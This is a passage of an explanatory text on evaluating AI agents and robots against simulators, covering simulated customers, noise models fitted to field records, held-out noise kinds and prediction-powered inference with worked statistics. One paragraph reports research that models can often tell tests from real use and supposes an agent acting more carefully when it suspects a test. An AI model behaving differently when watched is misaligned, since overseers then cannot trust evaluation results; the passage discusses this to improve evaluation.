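Customer service tests, including those in AgentNoiseBench, have to simulate people, usually with a second language model that plays the customer. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a workshop of more than 40 experts, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) call current simulations of this kind poor proxies. They argue that human behavior is hard to reduce to probabilities, and that even experts only partly understand how people learn and adapt.

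*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from τ-bench. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Changing the language model that played the customer also changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. That is more than the average loss of eight points from user noise on τ²-bench in AgentNoiseBench, so an experimenter who changes this model between noise levels could mistake the result for an effect of noise.

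The errors on hard and moderate tasks partly cancel in an average, so a simulated success rate might be close to the real one even though the simulation is inaccurate on both kinds of task. A sweep over noise levels could still give misleading results, because noise makes moderate tasks harder, and the simulated customer introduces the opposite error on hard tasks.

An agent may also recognize that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, though not as well as people did. If an agent behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its success rate in simulation may be higher than in real use at every noise level.

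Tabassi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't replace field tests such as controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users. They say predictive validity, meaning how well a test forecasts performance in real use, still needs research.

### Fitting the noise to field records

The oldest remedy is to measure real errors and copy them in the simulator. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* repeats advice from 1993 to base a simulator on data from the real robot, add noise to sensor readings and the effects of actions, and check the result against the robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey followed this approach with a simulated Khepera, using measurements of how its sensors and wheels behaved. They wanted to test whether careful measurement and a proper treatment of noise would let control programs developed in simulation work on the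 real robot. According to *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, such studies confirmed that programs transfer better when the simulated conditions are closer to the real ones.

An error rate alone isn't enough to copy, because the pattern of the errors also matters. Suppose field records for the two-door task show that 85% of sounds are right, but that two sounds in a row agree 90% of the time. Independent sounds of that accuracy would agree only 74.5% of the time, so the errors must repeat. One simple model is that each sound copies the one before it with probability c and is otherwise independent. Then

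c + (1 − c) × 0.745 = 0.90,

which gives c ≈ 0.61. When the experimenter adds this copying to the simulator, the success rate of an agent that waits for a lead of two falls from 97% to 87%.

Records have their own gaps, because they contain only errors that someone noticed and checked against the truth, and they cover only situations that the recorded agent encountered. If the old delivery robot never entered the basement, its records can't show how the sensors behave there, and a new robot that goes there will face errors that the simulator lacks. Conditions may also change after the recording. At the workshop that Hexmoor and DeSiano summarize, Paolo Petta and colleagues raised the problem that an agent's model of the world can become badly wrong over a long run. The same can happen to a simulator.

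### Holding out kinds of noise

No record covers every future surprise, but an experimenter can estimate how much an unfamiliar one might reduce the agent's performance. To do this, the people who build and tune the agent see only some kinds of noise, and another group keeps the rest for the final test. Tabassi and colleagues similarly recommend test environments that differ meaningfully from those used in training.

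Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs with familiar noise and in 88%, 85% and 52% of runs with three kinds that its builders never saw. The average of the last three is 75%, but it doesn't predict how the agent will do with another unfamiliar kind, because nobody drew the three at random from all the kinds it could meet in the real world. The 52% is more useful because it shows that at least one plausible kind of noise can eliminate almost half of the agent's successes, and the experimenter can investigate why.

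Researchers have little incentive to publish such a number. In *Against State-of-the-Art Performance*, a short conference talk, Ruml asks whether journals should require results that show a technique failing. Ruml argues that small benchmark problems are meant to predict behavior on new and complex ones, and a prediction needs to include where the method stops working.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

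Real trials are expensive and simulated ones are biased, but a statistical method called prediction-powered inference can combine them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots in a system called SureSim. The experimenter draws a large set of environments at random and picks n of them, also at random, for real trials. Those n environments get a simulated run as well, and the other N get only a simulated run. Let Y be the real outcome in an environment, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and f the simulated outcome. The estimate of the real success rate is

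(1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)].

The first term is the simulated success rate over the N environments. The second measures the simulator's error in the n environments with both simulated and real results, and corrects for it. On average, the simulator's bias cancels, however large it is.

Suppose a delivery robot makes 50 real trials, each paired with a simulated run, and 1,000 other simulated runs. The table shows the pairs.

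| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 29 | 1 |
| Real failure | 9 | 11 |

The robot succeeded in 60% of the real trials and 76% of the paired simulated ones, so the correction is −16 points. If it succeeded in 72% of the other 1,000 simulated runs, the estimated real-world success rate is 72 − 16 = 56%.

The estimate's variance is Var(f) ÷ N + Var(Y − f) ÷ n. The simulated and real results differed in 10 of the 50 pairs, so Var(Y − f) = 0.20 − 0.16² ≈ 0.174, and the variance is 0.202 ÷ 1,000 + 0.174 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.0037. The standard error is 6.1 points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 real trials alone. About 65 real trials would have given the same precision, so adding the 1,000 simulated runs improved precision as much as adding about 15 real trials would have.

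A refinement multiplies the simulated results by a weight λ:

real average + λ × (average of the N simulated runs − average of the n paired simulated runs).

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best λ here is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 57% with the precision of 75 real trials. Unlimited simulated runs would raise the precision only to that of 77 real trials. The limit is n ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes, 0.59 in this example. After the first thousand simulated runs, improving the simulator would help far more than running it again.

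Here, ρ measures whether one program succeeds and fails in the same environments in simulation and in the real world, whereas the correlation that *PolaRiS* and *SimFoundry* report compares the average scores of different control programs. A simulator could rank every program correctly and still have a ρ of zero. The original formula would then give a less precise estimate than the real trials alone.

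The usual confidence interval, about 44% to 68% for the first estimate, relies on an approximation that can be poor with few real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes an interval that is valid for any number of trials. The method calculates one interval for the correction and another for the simulated average, then adds the two lower limits together and the two upper limits together. For an overall error rate of 5%, it allows about 4.5% for the correction and 0.5% for the simulated average. The uneven split makes sense because the correction depends on only a few real trials, so a stricter error rate would widen its interval much more than the simulated average's.

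The method depends on choosing environments at random. If testers run real trials in whichever rooms are easiest to set up, the correction will apply only to those rooms. Each real environment also needs a simulated counterpart, which can take a lot of work. *Beyond Binary Success* builds its counterparts with Gaussian splatting, a technique for reconstructing a 3D scene from photographs.

A noise sweep needs a separate correction at each noise level, because a simulator that overestimates goal achievement by 16 points without noise may overestimate it by 40 points with noise. Five levels with 50 pairs each would take 250 real trials. The experimenter can instead run real trials only at the lowest and highest levels and compare the two corrections. If they differ, the simulated curve has the wrong slope. With 50 pairs at each level and the spread in this example, the difference between the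 corrections has a standard error of about 8 points. The difference must therefore be about 23 points or more for the experimenter to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
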